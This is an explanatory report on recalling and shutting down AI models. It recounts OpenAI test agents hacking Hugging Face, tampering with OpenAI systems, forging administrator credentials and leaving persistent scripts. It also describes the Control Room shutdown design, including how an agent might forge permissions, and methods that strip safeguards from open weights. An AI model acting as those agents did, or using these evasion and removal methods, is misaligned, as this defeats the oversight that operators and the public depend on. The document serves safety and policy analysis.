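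When Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, OpenAI still did not know that its own agents were responsible. The next day it contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). On 19 July, an alert about separate tampering with OpenAI's own systems started the investigation that led back to Hugging Face. If the agents had not tampered with OpenAI's systems after 13 July, the company might have taken much longer to discover their role in the attack.

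OpenAI began stopping the tests on 19 July and blocked ExploitGym entirely on 20 July, a week after the intrusion at Hugging Face. Hugging Face could not have asked for an earlier shutdown because neither company knew whose model was carrying out the attack.

Even on its own computers, OpenAI took several more days to finish shutting down that family of models. By 23 July staff reported that they had shut down everything using it, but on 29 July they found and stopped another, little-used version. Halting a model also did not remove what its agents had left behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found key material and code that earlier agents had stored on the server and used them to regain administrator access, according to the OpenAI technical report.

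OpenAI had monitors that read models' reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it was not running them on these tests. It says its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. *OpenAI Offers Straight Laced Postmortem*, a commentary on LessWrong, argues that reasonable monitoring, including the kind OpenAI routinely applies to customers' use, would have caught the activity. It also criticises the technical report for saying that early signals "could" have triggered an earlier response. OpenAI's blog post that day said they "should" have.

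### When the provider is unwilling or has no choice

A provider that knows about a problem may prefer to keep its model running, because it loses money while the model is off and customers may move to a competitor. Before the June order, the administration had asked Anthropic to pull Fable voluntarily, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted, according to a Politico report that Bove cites. If Fable was as safe as Anthropic believed, he was right to resist. But a provider with a dangerous model might also resist, and outsiders could find it hard to tell the two cases apart.

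Governments can overcome this reluctance by ordering a shutdown, a power the European Commission now has over general-purpose models in the EU. In June, Anthropic had to obey a shutdown order first and argue afterwards, because it could not claim that a worldwide shutdown was impossible. A company that had published its weights could have made that claim.

Governments may not need a formal order to restrict a model. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at the US government's request, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this wasn't quite the process the company considered optimal. Sobhan reports that some European lawmakers called Washington's power to cut off access a "kill switch" and said it strengthened the case for the EU to have its own AI. Their complaint holds even if the June order was correct, because European users had no say in it.

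### Automatic shutdown

After the July break-in, OpenAI set up its monitors to page researchers and security engineers when a model does something that looks dangerous. For the most severe alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI is also building tools to end a test if nobody responds, and eventually wants "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues". It told two Democratic members of Congress about this work on 2 September but did not give them the logs of the July incident (The Next Web, *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability*, 2026). One of the members, Greg Casar, called the refusal deeply concerning.

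In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system for stopping models across its research computers. It can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene, according to OpenAI's *Control Room*. The Chinese news site 凤凰网 describes the process in *OpenAI部署AI“控制室”* (2026). To stop a job, a monitor sends its identification number to Control Room. The next time the job requests output from the model, the software running the model checks whether the job still has permission, and refuses. Stopping can take up to 35 seconds because the software stores recent permissions for a short time, and OpenAI is working to reduce this delay. If Control Room breaks down, or someone switches it off or tampers with it, the software refuses all requests until the system is working again.

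This last feature matters because the agents in July had gained administrator access to some of OpenAI's own systems. An agent that disabled Control Room would also cut itself off from the model. It might do better to forge a valid permission, as the July agents forged administrator credentials.

The 35 seconds start only when a person, or eventually a monitor, decides to stop the job. In the summer OpenAI took more than three weeks to block the ExploitGym tests after the first alert about one of them. A faster switch would have made little difference without better monitoring and more willingness to act on it. Monitors can also miss many attacks. Axios reported that when Anthropic tested its own monitor on 40 simulated attacks, with ten attempts at detecting each, the monitor missed 20 of them on every attempt and caught only eight all ten times.

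Acting on every alarm also has drawbacks. If OpenAI stops a research job by mistake, it loses some work and time, but mistakenly shutting down ChatGPT would interrupt hundreds of millions of people, some of them in the middle of something important. Control Room covers only research, and OpenAI says it already has other ways to take its public services offline.

Control Room can't stop programs that a model has already placed on someone else's computers. In July the agents left a script on Hugging Face's servers that checked for new commands every five seconds. Cutting off the model would have stopped its agents from sending new commands, but Hugging Face would still have had to find and remove the script. Control Room also wouldn't affect a stolen copy of the model. Since the break-in, OpenAI has also been tightening access to its weights.

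## Why released weights cannot be recalled or patched like software

A developer that hosts a model can shut it down, though it may do so late or for a bad reason. Once the weights are on other people's computers, the developer can do little more than publish a warning and a better version. Software companies have had a similar problem for decades, since most programs also run on machines their makers don't control, but they still get many faults repaired. Their methods are much less effective for weights, partly because of how a weights file works and partly because some of the people who have one would rather keep the fault.

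### The steps of a software recall

On 17 November 2026 Oracle released a fix for Java4Shell, a flaw in the Java software that many companies run on their servers. The response followed the usual steps of a software recall.

Before software can be patched, someone has to report the flaw. The people who found Java4Shell had used it to take over two business programs, Jira and Keycloak, without a password, according to CrowdSec's *Java4Shell (CVE-2026-114938)* (2026). Then someone has to identify the affected versions. Java4Shell mainly affects Java 17.0.6 and later on servers with certain recent Intel and AMD processors, so operators can check their version and processor to see whether they are likely to be at risk.

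Then somebody has to tell the users, many of whom don't know they have Java because it came inside another product. Cisco, Elastic, Red Hat and Siemens each explained how the flaw affected their products (Kovacs, 2026, *Java4Shell Exploitation Attempts Begin as Vendors Rush Out Advisories*). By 19 November attackers were trying to use the flaw, though nobody had confirmed a successful attack.

Each operator has to install an update to get the fix, including for copies of Java bundled with other programs. Operators can block attacks in the meantime. CrowdSec, which sells this kind of protection, had a rule for detecting attempted attacks 14 hours after the disclosure, and the company had seen no mass exploitation by 30 November.

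The last step is to get the old version out of use. A bank's phone app can refuse to connect until the customer updates it. Adobe built an expiry date into late versions of Flash Player, which stopped playing Flash content on 12 January 2021, but people who had kept an earlier version without the date could still use it. Many programs have no cut-off, so an unrepaired copy runs until somebody replaces it.

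### Patches that people don't install

On 12 May 2017 a program called WannaCry began spreading by itself between Windows computers, encrypting people's files and demanding a ransom. Microsoft had published a patch on 14 March for the flaw WannaCry used, but the program still infected more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries and disrupted about a third of the NHS trusts in England.

An off switch did more than the patch to stop the first wave of WannaCry. Before encrypting anything, the malware tried to contact an unregistered web address, and it shut down if it got an answer. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, found the address in the code and registered it, which stopped most new infections. He could halt copies he had never seen because each one contacted an outside server before encrypting files.

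Log4j, a small component that Java programs use to log their activity, shows how long a software recall can drag on. In December 2021 researchers disclosed Log4Shell, a flaw in Log4j that let attackers easily run their own code on other people's systems. The maintainers published a fixed version within days, but over the next three weeks they had to publish several more to deal with related flaws, including separate versions for older releases of Java. The dated updates in Sonatype's *Log4Shell Help for Central Publishers* (2021) show these later releases.

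When the Log4j flaw became public, more than 99% of Log4j downloads were of vulnerable versions, according to Woollacott's *One-in-ten log4j-core downloads are still vulnerable* (2026). A month later the share was still close to half, according to the title of IT Pro's *Nearly half of all Log4j downloads remain critically vulnerable*, and in March 2022 CyberTalk put it at 41%. Sonatype's *Unnecessary Risk* (2025) put the 2025 share at about 13%, or roughly 40 million of nearly 300 million downloads. In the latest count, which Woollacott reported in December 2026, 10.3% of downloads were vulnerable (2.49 million of almost 24.3 million), compared with nearly 12% for the whole year.

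These figures count downloads rather than computers, and automated systems often download the same component again each time they build a program. Sonatype's *2026 State of the Software Supply Chain* (2026) found that the three largest cloud companies accounted for more than 86% of downloads from Maven Central, the public library that distributes Log4j. The percentages are therefore more informative than the totals. Sonatype runs Maven Central, so it has the best data, but it also has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells tools for managing such components.

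Sonatype blames these downloads on neglect. Hardly any of the people responsible want a vulnerable Log4j. A programmer chooses a version once and nobody checks it again, or the component arrives inside another component and no team considers it theirs. Security tools produce more warnings than anyone can read, and managers reward new features over maintenance. The vulnerable share of downloads in 2025 was 8% in France and Brazil, 9% in the United States, 28% in China and 29% in India, which suggests that working habits matter.

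Sometimes installing a fix also takes a lot of work. Another Java component, commons-lang 2.6, has a flaw that can crash programs. Switching to a fixed version means rewriting much of the code that uses the component, and in the months after the fix, 99.88% of downloads were still the vulnerable version.

Maven Central could delete the faulty versions of Log4j, but it has left them up. According to CyberTalk, automated systems ask for an exact version, so removing one is risky for programs that depend on it. In March 2016, for example, projects around the world failed to build when an 11-line component called left-pad was removed by its author from npm, the main JavaScript library. npm restored it the same day. PyPI, the main Python library, uses a compromise called yanking, in which installers skip a version unless someone requests it by its exact number. Whichever policy a library follows,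 its decision affects only new downloads, not copies already installed.

### Recalling cars

American car recalls have stricter rules than software recalls and better statistics. A manufacturer that finds a safety defect must report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), write to the owners within 60 days and offer a free remedy. It then reports its progress for eight quarters, followed by three years of annual reports. NHTSA's *Report on Vehicle Safety Recall Completion Rates* (2025) measures that progress with a fraction:

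completion rate = vehicles remedied ÷ (vehicles recalled − vehicles exported, stolen, scrapped or otherwise unavailable)

For recalls that the major manufacturers issued from 2018 to 2022, the completion rate was 62.1% at the fifth quarterly report. More than a third of the available cars still had the fault over a year after the remedy came out, although the repair was free and the fault could hurt the owner. NHTSA's *Annual List of Recall Completion Rates* notes that vehicle recalls never expire, so the rate can rise later. The list covers recalls at their eighth quarterly report, and rates for individual recalls range from zero to 100%.

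A car with a mobile connection can receive some repairs over the air, without a trip to a dealer. Earlier in 2026, Tesla used such an update on more than 218,000 cars whose rear-view camera images lagged when drivers shifted into reverse (Quartz, 2026). Tesla resolved 99.2% of its 2024 recalls this way, while Stellantis did so in only one of its 72 recalls (Carscoops, 2025). These figures cover the remedies the companies offered, not how many cars installed them. But such an update can reach nearly every car that is still connected, because owners have to do no more than accept it.

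Of the ways to fix a product that is already in other people's hands, an over-the-air car recall is the most like updating a hosted model. It works because the car contacts the manufacturer, the manufacturer knows which version each car has, and the owner wants the car to be safe. A downloaded model normally doesn't contact its developer, and the developer normally doesn't know which version each operator is running. Whether the operator wants the model to be safe varies.

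### From one upload to many copies

Meta's first LLaMA model shows how quickly weights can spread. Meta announced it on 24 February 2023 and gave the weights only to researchers it had approved. About a week later somebody posted a BitTorrent link to them on the forum 4chan. BitTorrent users download pieces of a file from one another, so there was no central server to shut down. On 10 March the programmer Georgi Gerganov published llama.cpp, software that could run a compressed LLaMA on a MacBook. On 13 March Stanford researchers announced Alpaca, a fine-tuned version of the smallest LLaMA that had cost them less than $600 to make. Meta sent takedown requests for some of the copies, and Stanford soon closed its public demonstration of Alpaca, but neither step affected the files people had already saved.

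All this took less than three weeks, even though Meta had not released the model to the public. An ordinary open-weight release goes through the same stages, with the developer's encouragement.

Quantizing a model compresses it by storing each weight less precisely. A model with 7 billion weights takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per weight and about 3.5 gigabytes at half a byte. The smaller copy usually performs slightly worse but runs on cheaper computers. A platform can recognise a known file by its fingerprint, a short code calculated from the file's contents, but changing even one weight changes the fingerprint. A search for the original's fingerprint will miss every compressed copy.

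People also modify models on purpose, by fine-tuning them or by merging them, which means combining the weights of several models into one. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) describes a model going through a series of these changes. One person fine-tunes the original and alters or removes its safeguards, another compresses the result or merges it with another model, and a third connects that version to tools as an agent and uploads it again. Each upload can become the starting point for more versions. None of these people needs the developer's help, and the developer may never hear of them. Public online libraries now host millions of models, and a substantial share descend from a fairly small number of original releases.

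The number of downloads makes copies difficult to trace. When Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) wrote *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b was being downloaded more than 3 million times a month from Hugging Face alone. The paper contrasts it with GPT-4o, which OpenAI could return to an earlier version after the flattery episode. The download count is a poor guide to the number of copies because it misses those that people pass to each other and probably includes automated systems fetching the same file repeatedly, a pattern that Sonatype sees in both AI model and software libraries.

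### Where the recall fails

The first step of a recall, finding the defect, works well for open weights, perhaps better than for hosted models, because outsiders can test the file and report what they find.

Identifying the affected versions is harder. Bengio and colleagues warn that developers who build on an open-weight model inherit its flaws, including weaknesses that attackers can exploit. But further training can also remove a flaw or add a new one, so Toh and Jain argue that a safety test of the original doesn't carry over to models built from it. An operator could check for Java4Shell by looking up a version number, but may have to rerun the safety test on a model that somebody has fine-tuned, merged and compressed, and may not know which original it came from. Casper and colleagues add that the people involved often work in different countries, so it is harder to establish who is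 responsible for a fault.

The publisher of an open-weight model cannot reliably tell users about a fault, because it has no list of them like a car maker's list of registered owners. It can put a warning on the download page, but people who already have the file have little reason to look there. Professional users will probably hear about a serious fault from the news or their suppliers, but a hobbyist who saved a compressed copy a year ago may not.

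The developer can easily publish a repaired model, but installing it may be a lot of work. A programmer can often fix a flaw in ordinary software by changing a few lines, but retraining a model to fix one fault can shift its behaviour elsewhere in ways that nobody can fully predict. A careful operator therefore has to test the new version before relying on it, and anyone who fine-tuned the old one has to repeat the fine-tuning. Like the companies stuck on commons-lang 2.6, these operators may want the repair and still put it off for months.

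A developer cannot force the old version out of use, because the file holds only numbers for another program to read. It can't contact the developer, check a licence or look at the date. Hugging Face designed safetensors, a popular format for weights, so that opening a file cannot run any code. Older formats allowed attackers to hide malicious programs in a model, so operators are right to prefer the safer one. But the same design prevents a developer from building an expiry date or a remote check into the file. No one can stop a downloaded model the way Hutchins stopped WannaCry, because the copies don't contact any address before they start.

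A developer could put such a check in the program that runs the model, but operators can choose a different program, and several good ones are free and open for anyone to edit. A developer could also encrypt the weights and give the key only to approved machines. That would preserve some control, but the model would no longer be open-weight in any useful sense.

Once weights are available for public download, there is no way to roll back all the existing copies, according to a report by Bengio and colleagues that more than 100 experts helped to write. They think takedowns help, because removing a model from platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face makes it harder to get, and many casual misusers will give up. Motivated misusers can still get a copy from someone who saved or reposted it.

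A developer also could not tell how well a recall had gone. NHTSA can calculate a completion rate for a car recall because manufacturers know roughly how many cars they sold and how many they have repaired. Nobody knows how many copies of an open-weight model exist, or how many have been deleted or replaced with the repaired version.

### Who wants the fix

If poor adoption were the only problem, better reminders and easier updates would gradually solve it, as they have been doing for Log4j. The more serious problem is that software patches mostly protect the people who install them. A company that repairs Log4j is less likely to have intruders in its own network, and a driver who accepts a recall is less likely to crash. Even people who put off the fix have no reason to want the flaw itself.

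Users want some faults in AI models fixed, just as they do with ordinary software. If researchers discovered that a popular open-weight model plants security holes in the programs it writes, nearly every operator would want to replace it, and the stragglers would be careless, busy or uninformed. But if researchers discovered that the model gives unusually good help with making ransomware, criminals who want ransomware would have no use for a patched version that refuses, because that help is why they downloaded the model.

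This changes what a high adoption rate is worth. Imagine a million copies of a model, 100 of which belong to people who want to misuse it. If 99% of all operators install a patch, 10,000 old copies remain. When the fault endangers the operators themselves, that is an excellent result, because the number of people at risk has fallen by about 99%. When the fault is that the model helps with crime, all 100 misusers may be among the 10,000 who kept the old version, and the recall may have prevented almost nothing. (It would still stop a few people who might have turned to crime later, and make the old version a bit harder to find.)

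A public warning can even make things worse, because criminals who learn that version 2 of a model helps with ransomware and version 3 does not will know which file to keep. Software companies face a similar problem, since attackers study patches to find the flaws in the old version and then target people who haven't updated. Those people can protect themselves by installing the patch, but the victims of a misused model can't change the attacker's copy. A provider that hosts its model can avoid the problem by changing the model before announcing what was wrong with it.

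Many operators are indifferent to patches. The company described earlier, whose agent pesters strangers with sales messages, might not mind a repair that made the agent politer, but it won't spend a week testing one. Some of WannaCry's victims also harmed others unintentionally, since each infected computer could attack more. Reminders and regulation could get many operators like these to patch, because they are identifiable businesses and the repair would require little of them beyond effort. These measures would probably work less well on an operator who is hiding from the police and wants the old model for what it can do.

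### The xz backdoor

Operators without a central authority can act quickly when they all want the same thing. On 29 March 2024, Microsoft engineer Andres Freund announced that he had found a backdoor (a hidden way in for attackers) in xz, a compression tool that comes with most versions of Linux. He had been investigating why logins were taking about half a second too long. Somebody using the name Jia Tan had spent more than two years gaining the trust of the project's maintainer and then put the backdoor into versions 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

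Nobody could order the world's Linux users to remove those versions. But within about a day, Red Hat, Debian and other Linux distributors had warned their users and begun returning to older versions, and GitHub had closed the project's page. The first bad version was only five weeks old and had mostly reached test releases, so the attackers got little or nothing for their years of work.

Supporters of open weights can fairly cite this as evidence. Because the code was public, an outsider could trace a strange delay to its cause, and hundreds of organisations then repaired their systems without waiting for one company to act. If somebody discovered a backdoor in a popular open-weight model, Hugging Face, other companies that host such models and most operators would probably respond the same way.

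The response to the xz backdoor also depended on conditions that a recall of weights often lacks. Most Linux users get their software from a fairly small number of distributors, whose update systems tell millions of machines about new versions, so the response was more centralized than it looks. Freund found the backdoor early, and largely by luck. Most importantly, the backdoor threatened everyone who had it installed, which gave them a reason to remove it. If xz had instead contained something its users could use against other people, the distributors would still have removed it from their repositories, but anyone who wanted to keep a copy would have kept it.

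### When the central channel breaks things

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, software that companies run on their computers to detect intruders. The update crashed Windows machines, and many of them crashed again each time they restarted. CrowdStrike withdrew it after 78 minutes, but Microsoft estimated that it had already affected 8.5 million computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and systems failed at hospitals, banks and broadcasters. Computers that couldn't start couldn't download a fix, so staff had to delete the bad file from each one by hand.

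CrowdStrike could do this much damage because its customers let it change their software at any time, without a chance to test the change first. It had good reason to want that power, since new attacks appear every day and protection that arrives a week late may be useless. But mistakes reach customers just as fast. OpenAI's flattering version of GPT-4o reached its users in much the same way, whereas people who run downloaded weights can refuse an update.

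For an operator whose work depends on a model, this is a strong argument for local control. It is a weaker argument against central update channels in general, because a company can make them safer without giving them up. After the outage, CrowdStrike began sending such updates to small groups of machines first and let customers delay them. The publisher of an open-weight model cannot choose between fast and careful updates, because it has no channel to the copies.

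The two kinds of failure also last for different lengths of time. The CrowdStrike outage was huge and obvious, everybody affected wanted it to end, and the company reported that about 99% of its Windows installations were running again within ten days. Log4Shell has been public for five years, and one Log4j download in ten is still vulnerable. A faulty central update usually does more damage in its first hour than a fault spread across independent copies, but people can correct it. Which is worse depends on the harm. A hospital may well fear a sudden outage more than an old model that somebody else is misusing. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, the bigger danger is that it stays available for years and nobody can withdraw it.

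### Deciding before release

Since nobody can recall released weights, the most important precautions must come before publication. Casper and colleagues and Bengio and colleagues discuss staged release, in which a developer gives access to progressively larger groups before publishing the weights. The developer might offer the model only as a hosted service for some months, watch for unexpected uses, and improve the safeguards or change its plans. During that period it still has all the controls of a hosting provider. Staged release only delays the irreversible step. It is also better at revealing common faults than rare ones, because a few months of use by ordinary customers may not include anyone attempting a serious crime.

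Toh and Jain go further and argue that the public should never be able to download the most capable models. They want regulators to sort AI systems into three tiers. Small models for learning would stay open to everyone, research models would come with identity checks and usage controls that grew stricter with capability, and only vetted organisations could use the most capable models, through hosted or similarly controlled access. They accept that open weights bring real benefits, and think these justify losing control of weak models. The lines between tiers are hard to draw, because models that belonged in the top tier a couple of years ago may look ordinary today, and a model that seems safe on release may become more dangerous when somebody gives it better tools.

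Another approach is to assess what Bengio and colleagues call marginal risk, the risk a release would add to that from existing models and other technologies. This avoids blocking a model that adds no new risk. They warn, however, that small increases can add up over successive releases. Irreversibility makes this worse because developers cannot lower the baseline for comparison by withdrawing older models, so a slightly more dangerous model can always look like a small step from the last one.

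Weights that are kept private can still be stolen. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025, but they doubt that AI data centres could keep out the most capable attackers. A developer could not recall or patch a stolen model any more than a published one. Weights shared with a limited group can also leak without a break-in, as LLaMA's did.

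## How safeguards are removed from downloaded models, and what resists removal

A developer can't reach the copies of an open-weight model, but every copy includes the safeguards trained into its weights. If the original refuses to write ransomware, a copy on a stranger's laptop will too, without anyone having to notice the request or block it. These safeguards are the only restraint that comes with every copy, so they are the closest thing an open-weight model has to a central off switch. However, the developer has to build them in before release, and whoever runs the model can try to remove them.

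Some safeguards are much harder to remove than others. Leaving out a filter that runs beside the model takes no skill. Training away a model's refusals takes some skill and usually little money. Teaching a model something that its developer kept out of its training data can take much more text and computing power, and developers have had their most encouraging results with withholding data in this way.

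### Filters around the model

When Z.ai launched GLM-5.3 in August 2026, it said it had added several layers of protection. The reporters Baptista and Chen wrote that these included systems to screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and training to reject malicious tasks. Z.ai meant these protections to distinguish harmful activity from legitimate work, such as fixing bugs or testing a system's security with permission.

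Only the training changes the weights. Separate programs, like the classifiers around Claude Fable 5, normally do the screening and monitoring. Z.ai can run such programs on its own hosted service, but those protections are gone when someone runs the weights on their own hardware, as The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* points out.

Developers can still do some good by publishing filters alongside a model, because filters help operators control their own users. A school that runs a homework assistant on its own server, for example, may well want a filter to protect itself from what pupils might ask and what the model might answer. Casper and colleagues consider such filters very valuable for this reason, but trivial for anyone with the weights to disable. The filters therefore don't protect other people from the operator, who can turn them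 off.

Improving the filter doesn't change this. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* (2026), a paper on making models harder to misuse, notes that such filters can't stop an operator from changing the main model's weights.

### Refusals trained into the model

Developers usually wait until late in training to teach a model to refuse requests. The model acquires most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage, when it learns from trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). The developer then trains it to follow instructions and to decline some of them, often by having people rate its answers and reinforcing the ones they prefer. A model trained to decline a question about ransomware therefore usually still contains the information needed to answer it, so an operator can remove the refusal without adding any knowledge.

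In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), Arditi and colleagues studied 13 open-weight chat models with up to 72 billion weights. A model turns each request into long lists of numbers as it works, and the researchers compared these numbers for harmful and harmless requests. In each model they found one pattern, mathematically a single direction among thousands, that went with refusing. Suppressing it made the models mostly stop refusing harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. The suppression did little damage to the models' other abilities, and the researchers could make it permanent by editing the weights.

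Those models are old now, and refusals in newer ones may be harder to isolate. But an operator can also fine-tune a model until it complies. Casper and colleagues think enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the process difficult.

Most people who want a model without refusals don't need to remove the safeguards themselves, because they can download a version that somebody else has already modified. Casper and colleagues mention thousands of open-weight text models that people have fine-tuned specifically to disable safeguards. A safeguard that would stop 99 criminals in 100 may therefore soon protect nobody if the hundredth can remove it and shares the modified model.

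Operators also lose safeguards by accident. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. An update to the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2025) describes a stranger side effect, in which models that researchers had fine-tuned to write insecure code gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. A company that adapts a model for customer service might not notice such a change, since few customers ask for help with crime. Better testing would help such a company, which would probably want to repair the model, but it can't help when someone removes the safeguards deliberately.

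Some people also want fewer refusals for legitimate reasons, as the Hugging Face responders found in July. Refusals trained into a model's weights apply equally to defenders and attackers who send the same request. A provider, however, can check who its customers are and relax the rules for some of them, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos to trusted partners.

GLM-5.2, the model the responders switched to, had few safeguards to remove. The Next Web reports that it refused none of the offensive hacking and dual-use biology tasks that the nonprofit SaferAI gave it. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test on it. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, called GLM-5.2's performance on safeguards and security mixed, but also found that the model's safeguards allowed help with developing exploits, which are programs that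 take advantage of flaws in other software.

### Anthropic's study of GLM-5.3

Z.ai's next model had more safeguards, and on 29 September 2026 Anthropic published a study of how well they worked. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) examined how well the model could attack software and how easily someone could get it to do so.

In a test, GLM-5.3 built working exploits for web browsers in 50 of 410 attempts, or about one in eight, compared with 56 successes for Claude Mythos Preview. The difference of six could easily be due to chance. A lighter version of the model, GLM-5.3 Flash, built a reliable attack on the Chrome browser for $20.40 at Z.ai's prices, according to Le Fil IA (2026), a French news site summarising a report by the technology site The Decoder.

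The Anthropic researchers simulated an attacker using simple techniques to get around the safeguards. The techniques worked between 64% and 100% of the time. Even at the lower rate, an attacker who tried three times would succeed at least once about 95% of the time, if the attempts were independent. The same attacks failed against safeguarded Claude models. According to Le Fil IA, unlocked versions of GLM-5.3 were already circulating online by the end of September, so many attackers would not have needed these techniques.

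Anthropic has an obvious interest in these findings. It competes with Z.ai and sells access to hosted models. The result on GLM-5.3's abilities is the easier one to trust, because CAISI had already published its own assessment on 17 September and called the model the most capable open-weight one at cyber tasks. (CAISI belongs to a government that sees Chinese AI as a rival, but it does not sell models.)

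The comparison of safeguards needs more caution because Anthropic chose the attacks, and it presumably knows simple attacks on its own models well and has trained against them. A determined attacker would look for techniques that work on Claude in particular, as the Amazon researchers did with Fable in June. Still, the direction of the result is not surprising, because Anthropic can surround a hosted model with classifiers. However much Z.ai improves GLM-5.3's training, the model would have to withstand attackers who can also edit it.

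Z.ai and Anthropic disagree about whether this is an acceptable trade-off. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and limited it to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software before attackers had anything similar. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai presented GLM-5.3 as a challenge to that approach and argued that small security teams and open-source developers should also have access to advanced defensive tools. Fasano and colleagues accept that GLM-5.3 can benefit defenders, but they think its lax safeguards give malicious users significantly more power.

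Both companies are partly right. Small teams missed out on Mythos Preview, and they maintain a lot of software that everyone else depends on. But only about five months after the restriction began, an open-weight model could do nearly the same work. If that pattern continues, central control of the best hacking models gives defenders a head start of months, which is valuable if they use it to repair software.

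### Trying to make a model forget

A model that refuses a request usually still has the knowledge to answer it, so some researchers have tried to remove the knowledge itself. Unlearning is further training that aims to make a finished model forget a subject without affecting its other abilities. If it worked, the model couldn't give useful answers on that subject even after an operator removed its refusals.

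Attempts to make models unlearn hazardous knowledge haven't worked well so far. Bengio and colleagues found that fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026), a guide for developers from November, describes attacks that needed as few as ten examples, none of them related to the forgotten subject. If a model can recover its knowledge of a subject from examples about something else, the knowledge must still have been in the weights. The guide concludes that these techniques obscure hazardous knowledge rather than remove it.

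Other researchers have proposed teaching a model false information about dangerous procedures, so that anyone who gets past its refusals receives instructions that fail. Casper and colleagues think this could complement refusals and unlearning. But the false information doesn't reliably carry over to related questions, and changing what a model has learned about one fact can alter others the developer wanted to keep.

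### Training against tampering

Another approach accepts that operators will try to modify the model and prepares it for that. In one version of tamper-resistant training, the developer simulates an attacker's fine-tuning over and over and adjusts the weights so that it achieves as little as possible. The aim is to make removing a safeguard about as much work as training the model again, when it now often takes a few steps of fine-tuning. (In each step, the training software shows the model a batch of examples and slightly adjusts the weights.)

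The inventors of these defences often report that they withstand thousands or tens of thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning. Casper and colleagues report that when other researchers attacked them, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps and standard methods failed within dozens. The figures aren't directly comparable, because a step can use many examples. *TamperBench* (2026) describes a wider "crisis of reproducible and realistic evaluation", because papers use different attacks, assumptions about the attacker and measures of success. To make results comparable, it introduces a common set of tests and runs nine kinds of tampering against 21 open-weight models, including some with special defences.

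Defences probably look stronger in their inventors' papers because developers tend to train against a narrow range of attacks. An attacker can choose a different attack or change settings, such as how far each training step moves the weights. The attacker also acts after the model is finished and can take as much time as necessary. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (2026) finds that attackers don't need sophisticated methods.

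Defences that survive several rounds of fine-tuning tend to leave the model less knowledgeable and less fluent. They may also hinder ordinary users, many of whom choose an open-weight model so that they can adapt it. The ideal defence would block one kind of learning and allow every other kind. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing*, from September 2026, describes a defence aimed at preventing a released model from acquiring one particular capability through later training, while keeping it useful for normal work. Most earlier defences try to preserve a model's refusals or its general good behaviour instead.

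Some researchers hope to replace this contest between attack and defence with mathematical guarantees. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the idea as promising for open-weight models, but nobody has demonstrated it on a model as large as the leading ones.

Developers could also withhold part of the model. Casper and colleagues discuss running some of its layers on the user's machine and the rest on the developer's server, so that the developer could stop the model by switching off its part. But the two machines have to exchange data for every token, which slows the model down, and an attacker may be able to reconstruct a small missing part. Encryption that lets a computer run a model without being able to read it would be more elegant, but in practice it handles models with only tens of millions of weights. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b is thousands of times larger.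 Casper and colleagues treat these methods only as possible stages on the way to a full release.

### Leaving the knowledge out

Since it is hard to make a model forget a dangerous subject, a developer might do better to filter the training data, removing documents on that subject before pretraining begins. An attacker who later removes the model's refusals would then also have to teach it the subject.

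O'Brien and colleagues tested this in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and tried to keep knowledge related to biological threats out of the filtered models. A simple search for suspicious terms flagged documents, and a small AI classifier then determined which of those to remove. The filtering used less than 1% of the computing power needed to train the model. The researchers could then compare the filtered models with one trained on unfiltered data, and attack them all in the same way.

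The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as existing defences added after training had withstood. The researchers saw no loss in the models' unrelated abilities.

This is the best result anyone has reported for a safeguard that stays in the weights, but removing it still costs far less than training a new model. The researchers had pretrained their models on about 550 billion tokens, so the attack used roughly one token for every 1,800 in the original training. Casper and colleagues estimate that an attack of several thousand steps might take only minutes and cost tens of dollars. Finding enough of the right text may be harder, but they say it is unclear how much of an obstacle that would be.

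The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer. An operator can supply such documents automatically by connecting a model to a search engine. The researchers found that an unlearning technique helped against this, but fine-tuning removed that protection. Lacking this knowledge may still limit a model, since people who know a subject are better at searching for answers about it, and the same may be true of models. Casper and colleagues knew of no direct test of this in large models.

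An operator may also be able to train an open-weight model on a hosted model's answers. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* cites research suggesting that even a safeguarded model's answers can be used to train harmful capabilities. If so, keeping knowledge out of an open-weight model depends partly on how well other companies guard their hosted models.

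### A contrary result from OpenAI

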